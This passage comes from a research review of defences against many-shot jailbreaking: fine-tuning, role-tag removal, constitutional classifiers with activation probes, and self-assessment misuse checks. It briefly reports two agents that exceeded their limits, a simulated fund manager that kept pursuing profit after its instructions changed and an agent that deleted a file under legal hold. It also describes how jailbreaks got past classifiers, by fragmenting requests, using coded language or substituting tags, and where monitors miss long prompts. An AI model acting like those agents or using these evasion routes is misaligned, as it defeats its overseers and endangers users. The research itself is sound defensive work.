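Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result from training. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, which included:

- many-shot attacks with 8 to 49 harmful questions and answers, or 8 to 65 insulting replies, each ending with an appropriate response
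- ordinary conversations about science and everyday matters
- a few number sequences to continue, to preserve in-context learning

They combined this with a second defence, in which the company hosting the model strips role tags from user input. An attacker then has to invent substitutes, so half of the attacks in the training data used invented tags.

The tests used up to 48 demonstrations and four sets of questions, two of them from sources not used in training. Ackerman and Panickssery plotted the logarithm of the average loss per token on a harmful answer against the number of demonstrations. The slopes below give the change in that logarithm each time the number of demonstrations doubled. A negative slope means added demonstrations still helped the attacker.

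| Test questions | Original model, tags removed | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model, tags removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, same source as training | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful, second source | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful, third source | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults, same source as training | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Fine-tuning removed the downward slope on three of the four sets. Oddly, it remained on the set whose questions came from the same source as the training data.

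The responses themselves improved even more clearly. These are the shares that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate, with 28 demonstrations for the third source and 48 for the others:

| Test questions | Original model | Original model, tags removed | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model, tags removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, same source as training | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful, second source | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
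| Harmful, third source | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults, same source as training | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Removing the tags was enough to stop nearly all the harmful answers, though not the insults.

The fine-tuning had small side effects. To test harmless in-context learning, the researchers showed the model strings of ones and zeros paired with strings of "odds" and "evens", without instructions. The fine-tuned model learned the rule as well as the original did. It refused fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous, while still refusing the toxic ones. It scored 7.73 on a conversation test, against 7.85 for the original, a difference that could easily be chance. In long ordinary conversations, however, judges who compared the models' replies usually preferred the original's, which explained more and used more lists.

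One task with ones and zeros is weak evidence that in-context learning survived in general. Still, the result counts against Millière's view that the problem is intrinsically hard to solve without severely undermining a model's capabilities, at least for a small model and prompts of this length.

On the set where the slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery expect jailbreaks to begin when the loss per token falls to about 1.0. They project that the fine-tuned model would reach that loss at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the context window they give for the model. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the projected attack should fit and someone could test it. The projection is rough, because if the slope varies within its stated margin of error, the model could reach that loss anywhere from about 240 to 480 demonstrations.

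### Why do the two studies disagree?

Ackerman and Panickssery say their fine-tuned model generalised beyond its training set only when the training data included examples with invented tags. They also suspect that removing tags worked so well because Llama 3.1 8B is too weak to make sense of unfamiliar tags.

Evidence from a larger model's activations supports that suspicion. Anil and colleagues had found that changing the tags, if anything, made the attack more effective. To see why, they computed the direction in the activations that separates user tags from assistant tags, then replaced the tags with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the activations of these words came to resemble those of the tags they had replaced. The model had learned the new tags from the prompt, so the defence was undone by the same in-context learning it was meant to counter.

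The number of demonstrations differed too. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 and tested on up to 30, which measures whether the defence extends to prompts three times longer. Ackerman and Panickssery tested almost entirely within the range they had trained on, and a slope that is flat in that range could still fall with more demonstrations. They reply that the 2024 study saw no change of slope as demonstrations ran into the hundreds, and that developers could train on longer attacks if the slope did change. The first point is weakened by the fact that the study gave those long prompts to models without this training.

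But length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If training protected a model only up to the lengths it was trained on, the curve in the 2024 study should have been flat up to 10 demonstrations and steeper after that. Anil and colleagues instead report that the training barely changed the curve's exponent.

A fairly cheap experiment could settle this. Researchers could take a small and a large model from one open-weight family and train four versions of each, with at most 10 or at most 50 demonstrations per prompt, and with or without invented tags. They would then test all eight models on prompts with several hundred demonstrations. If invented tags are what matters, the slope should flatten in every model trained with them. If it flattens only in the small models, the 2025 result is of little use to developers of frontier models. If the curves bend downwards soon after the longest prompt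 length used in training, this kind of training, too, only delays the jailbreak. Researchers should also test how well the same models learn several harmless tasks from long prompts, to show whether the slope flattens for those tasks as well.

### Screening the conversation instead

A developer can also leave the model as it is and check what goes in and comes out. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are models trained to do this, using artificial examples based on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked prompts and responses separately. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai.

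*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past this version by scattering fragments of a request through harmless text, or by having the model answer in coded language. Two of these attacks also lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. The developers still replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads each response together with the prompt, and then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed.

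The resulting system works in stages:

1. While Claude writes, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of its activations at every layer and turns it into a score for harm. The system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd token does not raise an alarm.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. This happened with about 5.5% of traffic.
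3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's score, and blocks the response if the total is too high.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to search for jailbreaks that work on many questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight such questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

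| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

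The savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain, because the last row is based on a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours of work. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The questions, the payments and the protected models also changed between tests.

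None of this required an account of in-context learning. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are harmful whether the attacker obtained them with 200 demonstrations or a clever story, so building the classifier doesn't require knowing why the model produced them. The probe uses the model's internals, but only as a source of useful signals.

### What screening leaves uncovered

These classifiers detect help with weapons of mass destruction, which is a small part of what demonstrations can make a model do. It is also unclear how well they work on very long prompts. In the tests on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues cut the data to at most 20,000 tokens, while the longest attacks on Claude 2.0 used nearly 70,000. The probe reads activations from the same model that the demonstrations are influencing, and harmful demonstrations can shift some of those activations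 towards the ones that harmless requests produce. The people searching for jailbreaks could have sent long prompts, but nobody has published how the probe's accuracy changes with the number of demonstrations.

A bigger gap concerns behaviour in which no single response is harmful. The simulated fund manager that kept pursuing profit after its instructions had changed was making ordinary trades, and the agent that deleted a file under legal hold had just correctly deleted a similar one. A monitor would need to know the instructions, the history and the status of the file to recognise such mistakes. A model that has picked up the character of a reckless adviser is similarly hard to detect, since much of its advice may be only slightly worse than it should be.

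*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on whole conversations. After each response, Anthropic asks Claude whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should look at it. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026 the method has also found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

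Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which may itself miss some cases. A 1% false-positive rate would mean 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations, which is tolerable for choosing which conversations people review but not for blocking responses. The model also assesses the conversation after reading the demonstrations that may have changed its behaviour, so they could change its judgement too. This check might also miss the drifting fund manager, because nobody in that conversation made a harmful request.

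Screening also works only when a provider hosts the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier and undo its safety training.

### Does a theory lead to a better defence?

If an account of the mechanism is valuable, a defence built on one should beat defences built without one. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, provide a test with models that read both text and images. Like other Bayesian accounts, theirs treats each demonstration as evidence, in this case for a safe mode or a harmful one:

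log odds of the harmful mode = log prior odds + evidence from harmful demonstrations − evidence from harmless ones

The equation predicts that attacks work better as the number and share of harmful demonstrations increase. With a correction for redundancy, it also predicts that more varied topics make attacks more effective. These predictions held in seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, but almost any theory of in-context learning would make them. The equation also implies that a demonstration's position doesn't matter, which Dai and Patel's results contradict.

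The defence follows from the minus sign. A detector estimates how risky the prompt is. The system leaves low-risk prompts alone, may refuse high-risk ones outright, and adds harmless demonstrations just before the final request when the risk is in between. These are the results for text attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B, with the model's average score on tests of ordinary ability:

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary ability |
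|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 72.1 |
| Examples of refusal | 41.0% | 71.6 |
| Harmless demonstrations, always added | 36.5% | 70.3 |
| AdaShield (adds a protective instruction) | 34.8% | 70.8 |
| ECSO (the model checks its own response) | 29.9% | 69.7 |
| Harmless demonstrations, added according to risk | 24.4% | 71.5 |

The full system performs best, but it is doubtful that the theory is the reason. The harmless demonstrations are the part that comes from the equation, and adding them every time did worse than AdaShield and ECSO, neither of which uses the equation. The rest of the improvement came with the detector, an input classifier. Running the detector alone, with the same threshold for refusing, would show how much the demonstrations contribute. The attack also still succeeds a quarter of the time.

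A more direct use of the model's internals failed. Ackerman and Panickssery reasonably hypothesised that the model mistakes the invented assistant for itself, and they tried to correct this by steering its activations. They used a vector for recognising its own text and others for the difference between user and assistant, at many layers and strengths. The steering was either too weak to matter or disrupted ordinary in-context learning along with the jailbreak. Training the model with the vectors did not reliably beat plain fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues had more success steering particular attention heads, though against a different attack.

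### Is understanding a prerequisite?

Defences can reduce harm without an account of how in-context learning works. Warnings, refusal training, tag removal and classifiers all reduce the harm that demonstrations do, and their designers did not need to know whether a model infers a latent concept or runs something like gradient descent. GPT-OSS-20B hardly responded to demonstrations of compliance in Dai and Patel's tests, although its developers had no agreed theory to work from. Similarly, doctors relied on general anaesthesia for well over a century while scientists argued about how it works, because doctors could observe its effects on patients.

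The best argument on the other side is that attackers search for the cases where a defence fails, while patients do not search for the dose at which an anaesthetic fails. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody in their paid programme found a jailbreak that got the two-classifier system to answer every question in nearly full detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

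An account of in-context learning might not have prevented that, because those jailbreaks may have worked through a different mechanism. It could help in a more limited way.

Researchers can predict how a defence will perform on prompts longer than those tested by extending a fitted curve, without knowing the mechanism. But the fit gives no reason to expect the curve to have the same shape at 500 demonstrations as at 48. If they knew which change in the network had flattened the curve, they could check whether that change still operates in a much longer prompt. For a model with a fixed context window, though, developers can often test the longest prompt that fits.

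Ackerman and Panickssery separated harmful from useful learning through training, as far as their tests could show. An account of the mechanism would mainly help when such training fails. It could show whether the two kinds of learning diverge somewhere in the network and, if they do, give developers a better place to intervene.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a hosted chatbot where the danger is detailed help with weapons, test results for several independent layers of defence may be enough, without an account of how in-context learning works. The argument for needing an account is strongest when the safety case claims that an agent will keep to its instructions through weeks of its own accumulated history, because there is no single forbidden output to screen for and there are far too many possible histories to test. Anwar and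 colleagues' cautious version of the claim that defences need such an account holds in this case.

In one experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict the invented assistant's harmful replies, hoping that it would learn to tell them apart from its own. This was "remarkably effective" at flattening the slopes, and the model's responses and abilities looked good in their tests. They abandoned the method anyway, because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour. They could not tell from their tests whether it had learned to recognise the harmful replies as another assistant's or to imitate them. To find out, they would have needed evidence about what the training had changed inside the model.
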